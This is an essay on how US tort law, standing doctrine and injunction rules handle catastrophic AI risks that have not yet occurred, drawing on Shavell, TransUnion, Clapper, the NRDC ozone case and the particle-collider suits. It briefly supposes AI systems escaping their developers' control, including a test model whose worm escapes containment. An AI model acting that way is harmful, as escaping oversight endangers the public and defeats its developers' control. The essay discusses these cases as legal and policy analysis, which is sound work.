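# Tort law and catastrophic AI risks that have not yet happened: the barriers to suing and the alternatives

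## Why a tort suit normally waits for harm

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, usually for money. It covers car crashes, medical mistakes, defective products and polluted wells. In the United States, judges made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. It covers a new technology even before any legislature has passed a statute about it, so it is one of the few bodies of law that already apply to every company building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day).

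Much of what people fear from AI systems has not happened. A model might help someone carry out a devastating attack, or escape the control of the people running it. Such a danger is an unrealized risk, meaning a chance of harm that has not yet harmed anyone. It is also a catastrophic risk if the harm would be too large for any company to pay for, up to human extinction, even if the chance of it is small. Two lawsuits filed in American courts in 2026 ask judges to halt the development of more capable models. This departs from the usual order in tort law, where a suit follows the harm.

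### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most suits over accidents are for negligence, and the plaintiff has to prove four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care; the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have; the breach caused the plaintiff's injury; and the injury is of a kind the law compensates, typically bodily harm or property damage. If any element is missing, the claim fails, however reckless the conduct was.

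Duty is probably the easiest of the four to establish against an AI developer, because a company generally owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. To decide whether the company breached that duty, courts look at statutes, expert opinion and industry safety practices. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and destroys property around the world. The company may well be liable for its poor containment. If the worm had not escaped, the company would have been just as careless, but nobody would have a claim against it because nobody would have been harmed.

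Causation is hard to establish even after harm has occurred. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. When a third party misuses a model, the developer can also argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. In most courts, unforeseeable misuse breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury. AI companies' public warnings about the same kind of misuse make that argument harder to win.

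Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may turn out to be unusually large, but courts rarely add to the list. Some states might also treat AI systems as products, and product liability is partly strict. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff must still prove that the company caused an injury, so the company whose worm is still inside its test environment owes nothing here either.

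American courts have begun to hear tort suits over general-purpose models, and these suits follow the ordinary pattern of harm first, then a claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a first batch of them. The harms that have drawn legislators' attention include suicides that plaintiffs attribute to chatbots. Whatever the merits of those cases, someone has died, and a family can point to the loss.

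### Standing and damage are separate barriers

A plaintiff who sues over a risk that has not yet caused harm faces two obstacles that look alike and that commentators often confuse. One is standing, the right to bring a claim before a given court. The other is the damage element just described, which is part of the tort itself.

The standing requirement in federal court comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal judges to real cases and controversies. The plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete and particular harm that is actual or imminent. The Supreme Court has set strict tests for when a risk of harm qualifies. A federal judge who finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong. But Article III does not bind state courts. States have their own rules about who may sue, and some are much looser, so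 a plaintiff who fails in federal court may be able to sue again in state court.

A negligence claim requires damage whichever court hears it. Suppose that a computer owner sues the careless company on the day before the worm escapes. A federal judge would probably dismiss the suit for lack of standing. A state judge might hear the case and still dismiss it, because the owner has lost nothing that negligence law compensates. A state legislature can pass a statute that allows suits without damage in its own courts. Congress can create new rights to sue, but it cannot exempt a federal plaintiff from Article III's standing requirement.

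A plaintiff can also have standing but a weak negligence claim. A business that pays to protect its computers from a worm that is already spreading may have a financial loss concrete enough for standing. But in most states, negligence law gives little or nothing for purely financial loss to a plaintiff who is a stranger to the defendant.

Tort law sometimes allows a suit without damage. A landowner can sue a trespasser who has harmed nothing. Some states let people who have been exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical monitoring before any illness appears, though other states refuse. These are exceptions, and even the monitoring cases start from an exposure that has already occurred, whereas a stranger to an AI company who fears its next model has not yet been exposed to it.

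### Money afterwards, or an order beforehand

So far the plaintiff has been asking for damages, which means money for harm already suffered. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, to prevent a threatened wrong before anyone suffers from it. To get one, the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the harm really is coming, often that it is close, and that money could not repair it later. A catastrophe would clearly meet the last requirement, but proving that one is coming is much harder when experts disagree about the odds and nothing comparable has happened before.

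An injunction is in effect what Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) calls "privately-initiated regulation", because a potential victim uses the power of the state to make a potential injurer take precautions or stop the activity. It shares a weakness with regulation, since the court has to decide in advance which conduct is worth stopping. That requires some estimate of the risk, the cost of precautions and the benefits the order would sacrifice, whereas a court that awards damages under strict liability needs to measure only the harm that occurred. But an injunction does not depend on the defendant's ability to pay damages, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

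### How the prospect of paying deters

Waiting for harm is not a serious defect in ordinary cases, because people can take future liability into account when they decide how to act. A driver who expects to pay for a crash has a reason to slow down before one happens.

In a simple economic model, x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if the accident happens. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. Let x* be the spending that minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays h whenever an accident happens, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at x*, a company that spends x* owes nothing for accidents and has no reason to spend more. If it spends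 less, it is liable for all of h, so it again chooses x*. J. P. Brown first proved these results in 1973.

The two rules lead to different amounts of risky activity. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has too little reason to reduce or stop the activity. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, an economics dictionary entry, extends the point to any conduct that courts would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. In the case of AI, a jury can assess whether a developer tested a model properly before release, but negligence law does little to constrain the research decision to train the model at all.

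Deterrence is the main justification for having a liability system. The same entry cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If compensation were the only aim, ordinary insurance would deliver it far more cheaply. It is therefore a serious problem for tort law if the prospect of paying damages fails to deter. This can happen with a catastrophe because the company may be unable to pay, or nobody may be left to collect. A plaintiff can't make up for the weak deterrent by suing for damages earlier, because no injury has occurred yet.

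Courts also develop the law slowly, through individual cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a judge rules on them. This hardly matters for car crashes, which are frequent enough to keep bringing new cases to court, but the first case that could resolve the law on a catastrophe may arise from the event that the law should have prevented.

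### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay. The excess does not deter the defendant, because it will never pay that part. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one. The paper's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

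In the model, a company whose assets y are less than the harm h minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of harm. Under strict liability, it spends less on care as its assets fall, and below some level of assets it spends nothing.

Suppose, using invented but not absurd figures, that an AI developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The most the company can lose in court is everything it has, so its expected liability is at most 1 in 1,000 of $100 billion, or $100 million a year. Suppose also that a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk.

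| Per year | Society | Firm under strict liability | Firm under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $50 million | $0 |
| Saving | $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| Saving minus the $1 billion cost | +$4 billion | −$950 million | −$900 million |

Society would still benefit if the precaution cost four times as much, but a firm that considers only its expected liability would not buy it even at a fifth of the price. The negligence column assumes that courts would treat this precaution as reasonable care, so a firm that adopts it would not be liable. Shavell shows that this rule gives firms a stronger incentive than strict liability does, and that a firm whose assets are somewhat less than the harm may still take full care. In this example, negligence doubles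 the firm's saving from $50 million to $100 million, because the firm eliminates all of its expected liability instead of half. Both savings are far below the $1 billion cost because the firm's assets are a hundredth of the harm.

For the precaution to pay for itself, the developer would need assets of $2 trillion under strict liability, or $1 trillion under negligence. Only the largest technology companies are worth that much, and the market value of a company that has just caused a disaster is likely to collapse before it has to pay any judgment. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges also sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or socially undesirable.

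The example leaves out motives that have nothing to do with damages. Executives may care about strangers, about their own families, or about staying out of prison. A catastrophe might also wipe out the company without any lawsuit, which gives its owners a reason for care but leaves even less for liability to add. And there may be an expectation of rescue. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats a lack of assets as a cap on what a firm stands to lose, and observes that the prospect of a government bailout caps the loss as well. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk.)

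Such a firm has little reason to insure itself. If the injurer with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the injurer would never have borne. For the AI developer the proportion is 99 percent, because an actuarially fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion a year, against an expected liability of $100 million. This is the case for making insurance compulsory, one of several remedies that Shavell considers. He also considers requiring a minimum level of assets, making a parent company liable for its subsidiary, regulating safety directly, and threatening criminal punishment.

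Another possibility is a tax on risk. Shavell imagines a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could easily pay the expected harm of $10,000 in advance, even though it could not pay for the harm itself. The AI developer in the example could likewise pay $10 billion in a given year, though doing so every year might put it out of business. That is not obviously a flaw in this model, because a firm that cannot earn enough to cover the expected harm it causes is probably doing more harm than good, unless its work has large benefits for people who do not pay for them.

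### When nobody is left to sue

States let families sue over a wrongful death, and a dead person's estate can often continue a claim the person had while alive. But these suits require survivors, a working court, and assets the court can seize. Human extinction would remove all three. A collapse of government could prevent liability almost as completely while leaving many people alive.

The lack of a working court after a catastrophe is a worse problem than insolvency, and more money does not solve it. A company that would become insolvent still expects to lose everything it has, which in the example gave an expected liability of $100 million a year. If half of the developer's 1-in-1,000 risk comes from events after which no court would function, its expected liability drops to $50 million. A precaution that guards only against those events saves the company nothing in damages, whether the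 company is worth $100 billion or $100 trillion. Liability insurance does not help either, since an insurer that expects never to receive a claim has no reason to charge for the risk.

Suppose a developer can fund only one of two safety programs. One prevents accidents that people would survive and sue over, and the other prevents extinction. Liability rewards only the first, so to the extent that tort law influences the choice, it favors spending on the smaller danger. Rules that apply before the harm occurs, such as licensing requirements or injunctions, do not have this bias, but someone must still be able to recognize the danger in time.

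### Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation

The liability described so far is ex post, meaning that the injurer pays after the harm. Ex ante regulation imposes duties that officials can enforce before any harm occurs. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that decide which works better for a given activity: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

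The case for liability is stronger when private parties know more than regulators, because liability lets them choose their own precautions and holds them responsible for the results. Frontier developers surely know more about their models than a regulator does. But they do not know enough, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives them a reason not to learn more. A company that investigates a danger and discloses what it finds may be supplying evidence to future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best available tort doctrine for AI, but calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks.

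Regulation has an advantage over tort liability when a company could never compensate its victims, for the reasons in the worked example. A safety rule can still bind such a company.

The threat of liability also deters less when a developer has a good chance of escaping suit. Everyday harms from AI may be hard to trace to a particular developer, as with the stolen bank login, and harms spread thinly over many people may be too small for any one of them to sue over. Extinction would rule out a suit entirely, because no one would be left to bring it.

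Administrative cost is the one factor that seems to favor liability over regulation for catastrophic risk. Courts spend nothing until harm occurs, which may never happen if the event is rare, while a regulator has to be paid every year. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because a regulator would need to watch only a handful of companies. A specialist agency would cost very little compared with an expected harm of $10 billion a year.

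Three of the four factors therefore favor regulation for the catastrophic part of the risk, or at least weigh against relying on damages. This fits Shavell's general view that it is sensible to leave typical torts mainly to the courts and to directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise would probably choose regulation for AI if they had to choose between it and tort liability.

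Liability and regulation can be used together. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither reduces risk properly by itself, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or run out of money, and that using both is generally better. Regulation alone gives a company no reason to do more than the rules require, because it pays nothing for the risk that remains. Liability can provide that reason for accidents the company could pay for, and a breach of the safety rules gives an injured plaintiff strong evidence of negligence.

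## TransUnion v. Ramirez: when a risk counts as an injury in federal court

TransUnion v. Ramirez, the leading decision on whether a risk can count as an injury in federal court, began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan Maxima in February 2011. The dealership, in Dublin, California, ran a credit check. The report came from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, and carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

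TransUnion had compared only first and last names, not birth dates. Ramirez sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. For a willful violation, a consumer can claim $100 to $1,000 in place of actual losses, plus punitive damages. Ramirez represented a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts on their files. A jury awarded each of them $7,337.30, more than $60 million in all, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

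Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of these people's reports to potential creditors during the seven months that the case covered. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, Justice Kavanaugh (2021), writing for five of the nine justices, held that the 1,853 had suffered a harm much like defamation and had standing to claim damages over the inaccurate files, but that the other 6,332 lacked standing for that claim. He compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

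### The three-part test

Kavanaugh applied a test that Scalia (1992) set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a dispute over endangered species. A plaintiff must show an injury in fact that is concrete, particular, and actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct (causation) and that a ruling in the plaintiff's favor would probably remedy it (redressability).

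The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were conservation groups who objected to American funding of projects abroad. One member had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. When a lawyer asked for a date, she said that there was a civil war and that it would not be next year. Scalia held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. In a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, he also doubted that a ruling would help the animals, since the American agency supplied less than 10 percent of the Sri Lankan project's funding. A plaintiff who sues one AI company among several has a similar difficulty.

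A plaintiff needs more proof as a case proceeds. General allegations of injury may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but the plaintiff later needs specific facts and, at trial, evidence.

The dispute in *TransUnion* was about what makes a harm "concrete". Kavanaugh held that a harm is concrete only if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and that Congress cannot remove this requirement by statute. He imagined a law that gives every American a right to clean air and lets them collect $100 from any business that breaks a pollution rule anywhere in the country. People whom the pollution had not harmed still could not sue in federal court. The same reasoning would presumably stop unharmed people from suing there under a statute that gave every American $100 from any AI developer that broke a safety rule.

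### Why a risk can support an injunction but not damages

The 6,332 had a second argument, which matters more for AI. They said that even if an unsent alert harmed nobody, it exposed them to the risk that TransUnion would send it later. Kavanaugh answered that a plaintiff must establish standing separately for each remedy. Someone at risk of future harm can ask for an injunction to prevent it, if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". But a federal court cannot award damages for the risk by itself, because it does not count as an injury for that purpose.

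Kavanaugh reasoned that the victim can sue if the harm occurs, and that there is nothing to compensate if it never does. He gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he hits her, but not if she arrives safely. This reasoning makes sense for car crashes and credit reports. It works badly for a catastrophe that would leave no surviving victims or no courts, because nobody could then bring the suit that the plaintiff was told to wait for.

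Kavanaugh also thought the risk was too speculative on the evidence. Justice Elena Kagan asked in dissent why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the class's reports in seven months. But the majority wanted proof about the particular people whose reports had not been sent, which a rate for the whole class did not provide.

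Kavanaugh said in a footnote that the Court took no position on whether the distress a person suffers now from knowing about a danger could count as an injury. The 6,332 class members could not raise the point because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts. Someone who sues an AI company over the risk of extinction could raise it, since they know about the risk.

The rule that plaintiffs must show standing separately for each remedy can also limit what people who have already suffered harm can obtain. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom the police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again.

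### How likely the harm has to be

Federal courts usually take their wording on how likely a future injury must be from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance statute on the day it became law because they expected the government to intercept their calls and emails to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court (2013) ruled five to four that they lacked standing. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the lower court was wrong to accept an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of injury.

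The majority said the harm the plaintiffs feared depended on five steps. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, get approval from the special surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. The majority gave no probabilities, but if each step had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. The majority objected that the plaintiffs could only guess how officials would use their discretion, and it was reluctant to accept a theory that depended on predicting the decisions of the surveillance court's independent judges.

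A literal reading of "certainly impending" would rule out nearly every suit over future harm. The *Clapper* majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the Court presented the two as alternatives. Neither standard specifies a probability. The *Clapper* majority gave an example of a risk that did qualify: alfalfa farmers feared that genetically engineered plants would contaminate their crops. The farmers could show that growers were already planting engineered seed in the main seed-producing areas, and that bees carry pollen at least two to ten miles.

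In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court rejected two other arguments that an AI plaintiff might try. Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to protect their conversations, and the Court held that they could not "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. Otherwise, anyone could get standing by spending a little money. The plaintiffs also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could, but the majority said this was not a reason to find standing.

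### Multiplying a small risk by many people

Six and a half years before *Clapper*, a federal appeals court had accepted a far smaller probability of harm. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, argued that the EPA had allowed too much.

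The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules, at first dismissed *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* because the risk to the Council's members in any one year was trivial. The EPA's expert then told the court that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. On rehearing, Judge Randolph (2006) used lifetime figures and found standing. The EPA put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, and an industry group put it at 1 in 200,000.

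An organization can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. With N members who each run a risk p, the expected number of cancers is N × p. Taking N as 500,000:

- 500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5
- 500,000 × 1/129,000 ≈ 3.9

Randolph inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule. One person's cancer is more or less independent of another's, so the chance that at least one member gets cancer from the rule is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each member's risk and N is the number of members. That comes to between 92 and 98 percent. A risk that looks negligible for each member is therefore a near certainty for the group, although nobody can say which members will get cancer.

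Randolph expressed no opinion on whether courts should take a quantitative approach, and he repeated an earlier warning that lawyers could present any hypothetical injury as an increased risk. The group then lost on the merits.

He also noted that the appeals courts disagreed about small risks. He placed the Second Circuit on the more generous side and the Eighth Circuit on the stricter side. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit let a consumer challenge the government's failure to keep sick cattle, possibly infected with mad cow disease, out of the food supply. In *Shain v. Veneman* (2004), landowners objected to a sewage facility on a floodplain. The Eighth Circuit judges thought it speculative whether a hundred-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, would come while the landowners owned the land.

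The D.C. Circuit soon became stricter. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted a tougher federal standard for systems that warn drivers about underinflated tires, and argued that without it some of its members would have avoidable crashes. The D.C. Circuit (2007), in an opinion by Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, asked the group for more evidence, and dismissed the case the following year. ELR's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Safety Admin* (2008), a case summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, describes a two-part test in which the plaintiff must show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is taken into account. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk would surely fail the second part, even if it passed the first. Judge David Sentelle wanted to go further and abandon probabilistic harm altogether. Otherwise, he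 wrote in the D.C. Circuit (2008) decision, judges would find themselves "looking more and more like legislatures rather than courts".

The Supreme Court then cast doubt on the multiplication. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it refused to let the Sierra Club rely on the likelihood that some of its several hundred thousand members would visit the forests at issue. The group had to name a member who would. Randolph's ruling may survive this, since a thinner ozone layer exposes everyone and the group could name any member. But the court would then have to accept that one person's 1 in 129,000 risk as an injury, without multiplying it by the number of members.

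### How the lower courts have divided since TransUnion

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, finds that *TransUnion* settled little and left open questions on which the lower courts disagree. One is the question in Kavanaugh's footnote. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), hackers stole a former employee's personal and financial data from a drug-industry contractor and posted it on the dark web. The Third Circuit let her sue for damages before anyone had misused the data, because the risk of identity theft was substantial and had already caused her distress and expense, which the judges treated as concrete harms.

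The Seventh Circuit took a narrower view the same year in *Pierre v. Midland Credit Management*. A debt collector wrote to a woman about a debt too old to enforce in court, without warning her that a payment could revive it. The letter worried and confused her, but she paid nothing. The court held that neither the risk of paying nor the worry was an injury, and threw out a jury award to the class she represented. The facts of the two cases differ a good deal, since criminals already had the data in the first. Still, a plaintiff who relies on present anxiety about a future harm seems to have better prospects in the Third Circuit than in the Seventh.

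Injunctions have divided judges too. In *E.T. v. Paxton* (2022), students with disabilities challenged Texas's ban on mask mandates in schools, because it raised their risk of catching Covid. The Fifth Circuit held that they lacked standing. It was wary of "probabilistic standing", which it described as resting on "an increased risk that equally affects the general public". An AI catastrophe would come close to being the purest example of such a risk. (Whether a danger that everyone shares can be anyone's own injury is a separate dispute, which came up in the suits against particle colliders.)

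*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* argues that judges should stop looking for a probability threshold, because the Constitution does not contain one and because the probability depends on how one describes the injury. For example, a data breach victim has a small chance of losing money to fraud but has certainly been exposed to that risk. The article proposes that courts use the underlying law to decide which of these is the injury, and leave questions of timing mostly to other doctrines. It would also confine *Clapper* mainly to cases where nobody knows whether the challenged conduct reaches the plaintiff.

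This would help a plaintiff suing over AI risk avoid some of the most unfavorable language in the cases, since a catastrophe would affect everyone. But if what counts as an injury depends on the underlying law, a negligence plaintiff needs tort law to treat exposure to a risk as an injury, which it rarely does.

### Asbestos exposure without illness

*Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997) is the Supreme Court's main decision on the point. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, spent about an hour each working day for three years removing insulation from pipes in Grand Central Terminal in New York, which covered him in asbestos dust. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or other asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent. He sued his employer under a federal statute that lets railroad workers claim for negligence, seeking damages for his fear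 of cancer and the cost of future medical checks.

The Court had to decide what negligence law compensates, not whether the worker had standing, and it looked mainly to the common law of the states. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a worker without symptoms could not recover for fear of a disease that might appear much later. He worried that courts could not separate serious claims from trivial ones, and that liability would be unlimited and unpredictable. The Court also refused a lump sum for medical checks, because tens of millions of people may have had some contact with a harmful substance, and money spent on them might not be available for those who fall ill.

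State courts differ widely on whether a defendant must pay for medical monitoring before anyone falls ill. In two cases, people without cancer who had smoked the equivalent of a pack of Marlboros a day for at least twenty years sued the manufacturer to make it pay for chest scans. The highest court of Massachusetts allowed the claim in *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), provided that the smokers could show physical changes, even below the level of the cell, that raised their risk. New York's highest court rejected it in *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013) because it would not recognize a separate claim for monitoring without a present injury. Michigan had already rejected a monitoring claim in *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005), brought by people living along a river polluted with dioxin. West Virginia's rule is easier to meet than Massachusetts's, because in *Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999) its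 highest court required neither a present injury nor proof that a treatment for the disease exists.

California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, allows claims for medical monitoring but limits claims for fear. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people living near a landfill had drunk water containing chemicals that cause cancer. The state's Supreme Court held that a negligence plaintiff can recover for fear of cancer only if the cancer is more likely than not to develop. It relaxed that threshold for defendants who act with malice, fraud or oppression, including conscious disregard for other people's safety.

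### A 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe

Suppose a plaintiff persuades a federal judge that one developer's work has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill the plaintiff. If that chance stays constant, the cumulative risk is about 10 percent over ten years and 33 percent over forty. The first year's risk alone is well over a thousand times the lifetime cancer risk that Randolph accepted.

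A claim for damages would almost certainly fail anyway. Under *TransUnion* the risk itself is not an injury, whatever its size. The plaintiff could plead distress, and a court that follows the Third Circuit might accept that for standing, but negligence law would then be an obstacle. Buckley could not recover for distress even though he had inhaled asbestos dust and faced a risk of death of a similar order. In California the feared harm must be more likely than not, and the plaintiff's risk would fall below that threshold even over forty years, unless the developer's conduct was bad enough to relax it. The court would also first have to extend a rule about toxic exposure to people who have not been exposed to anything. Medical monitoring fits no better, because a scan can find a tumor early enough to treat it, but no test of the plaintiff's body gives early warning of an AI catastrophe. The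 plaintiff might instead ask the developer to pay for outside monitoring of its models, but that would go far beyond anything in these cases.

Courts also have a practical reason to refuse damages for risk alone. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 percent risk of losing it is worth $100,000. Paying that amount to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, roughly a year's output of the US economy, and the developer would owe it again the next year. In most years, the developer would pay plaintiffs for a disaster that did not happen.

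A plaintiff seeking an injunction has a better chance, because a risk of future harm can count as an injury. The plaintiff would argue that a 1 percent yearly chance of death is "substantial", since few people would board an aircraft with those odds. There is some support for this in the D.C. Circuit, which once accepted an increased risk of forest fire because the change in risk was "non-trivial". But 1 percent is far from "certainly impending", and it is the same yearly chance as the flood that the Eighth Circuit thought too speculative. The formal tests also depend on how likely and how near the harm is, and give no clear weight to its severity. I don't expect most federal judges today to find standing on the 1 percent figure alone.

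The parties would dispute the number itself. In the ozone case, both sides relied on the EPA's model and differed only over the result. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest mostly on expert judgment, and the experts disagree widely. A developer's lawyers would also break the risk into steps, as the *Clapper* majority did: the company trains a more capable model, the model turns out to be dangerous, the safeguards fail, and nobody contains the damage in time. If the predicted harm involves a terrorist misusing the model, it also depends on the choices of someone outside the lawsuit. A plaintiff would therefore do better to rely on the risk that the company loses control of its own system.

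Suing through a large organization would not help as it did in the ozone case, because a large membership would not make it nearly certain that at least one member would be harmed. If each of 500,000 members faces a 1 percent chance of death each year, the expected number of deaths is 5,000 a year. But the members would all die together or not at all, so there is a 99 percent chance that none of them will be harmed in a given year.

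Redressability is a further problem if rival companies are creating similar risks. An order against one developer might lower the total danger only slightly, or even raise it if a less careful rival took the lead. But the Supreme Court accepted a partial remedy in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions that the state sought could slow climate change but not stop it. A plaintiff who can show that an order would reduce the risk at all can therefore argue that the injury is redressable, though courts may give a state more leeway than a private citizen.

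Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the decision might do the company little good, because consumers could bring the same claims in state courts, which Article III does not bind, and the company could not move those cases to federal court. An AI developer that argues against standing in federal court likewise risks ending up in state court, perhaps in California, where the standing rule is looser.

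## The suits against particle colliders

The closest precedents for suing over human extinction are a few suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border where physicists smash subatomic particles together. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory which then had 20 European member states, built the collider and switched it on in September 2008. The plaintiffs feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth. None of the suits stopped the collider, and no court decided for itself whether it was safe.

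### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner filed the American suit in Hawaii in March 2008, without a lawyer. They sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, and asked for an injunction against operating the collider. Their complaint described three ways the world might end. The collisions might start a reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of very dense matter. They might create a microscopic black hole into which the Earth would fall. Or they might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off a different runaway reaction.

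The suits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act rather than tort law. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed the case because the American role in the collider project was too small to be a major federal action. Federal agencies had contributed $531 million, about 9 percent of the construction cost, and the United States had only a nonvoting observer's seat at CERN. Gillmor did not rule on the government's argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing. She wrote that the "extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

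Winning would have achieved little anyway. *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article (Johnson 2009), points out that a breach of the Act would only have required a pause while the agencies wrote an environmental impact statement.

Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and other western states. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges upheld the dismissal, but for a different reason. They held that Wagner lacked standing because he had not shown an injury in fact, which requires a "credible threat of harm". In their view, he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. The judges did not explain why they considered the fear speculative. They did not mention the physics or any probability, and they gave no weight to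 the size of the harm.

Wagner would have lost even if the fear had counted as an injury. CERN controlled the collider, but he had never properly served it with the lawsuit, so it was not a party. An order against the American agencies would have had no effect on the collider. The court marked its three-page opinion as non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts, though an AI developer can cite it as an example of how judges react to such claims.

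### What the German court required

A suit in Switzerland failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. Opponents including the German biochemist Otto Rössler also asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the launch. The court refused in August 2008. Johnson describes the refusal as a brief email that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that a claim based on the right to life was still pending, but CERN started the collider less than two weeks later.

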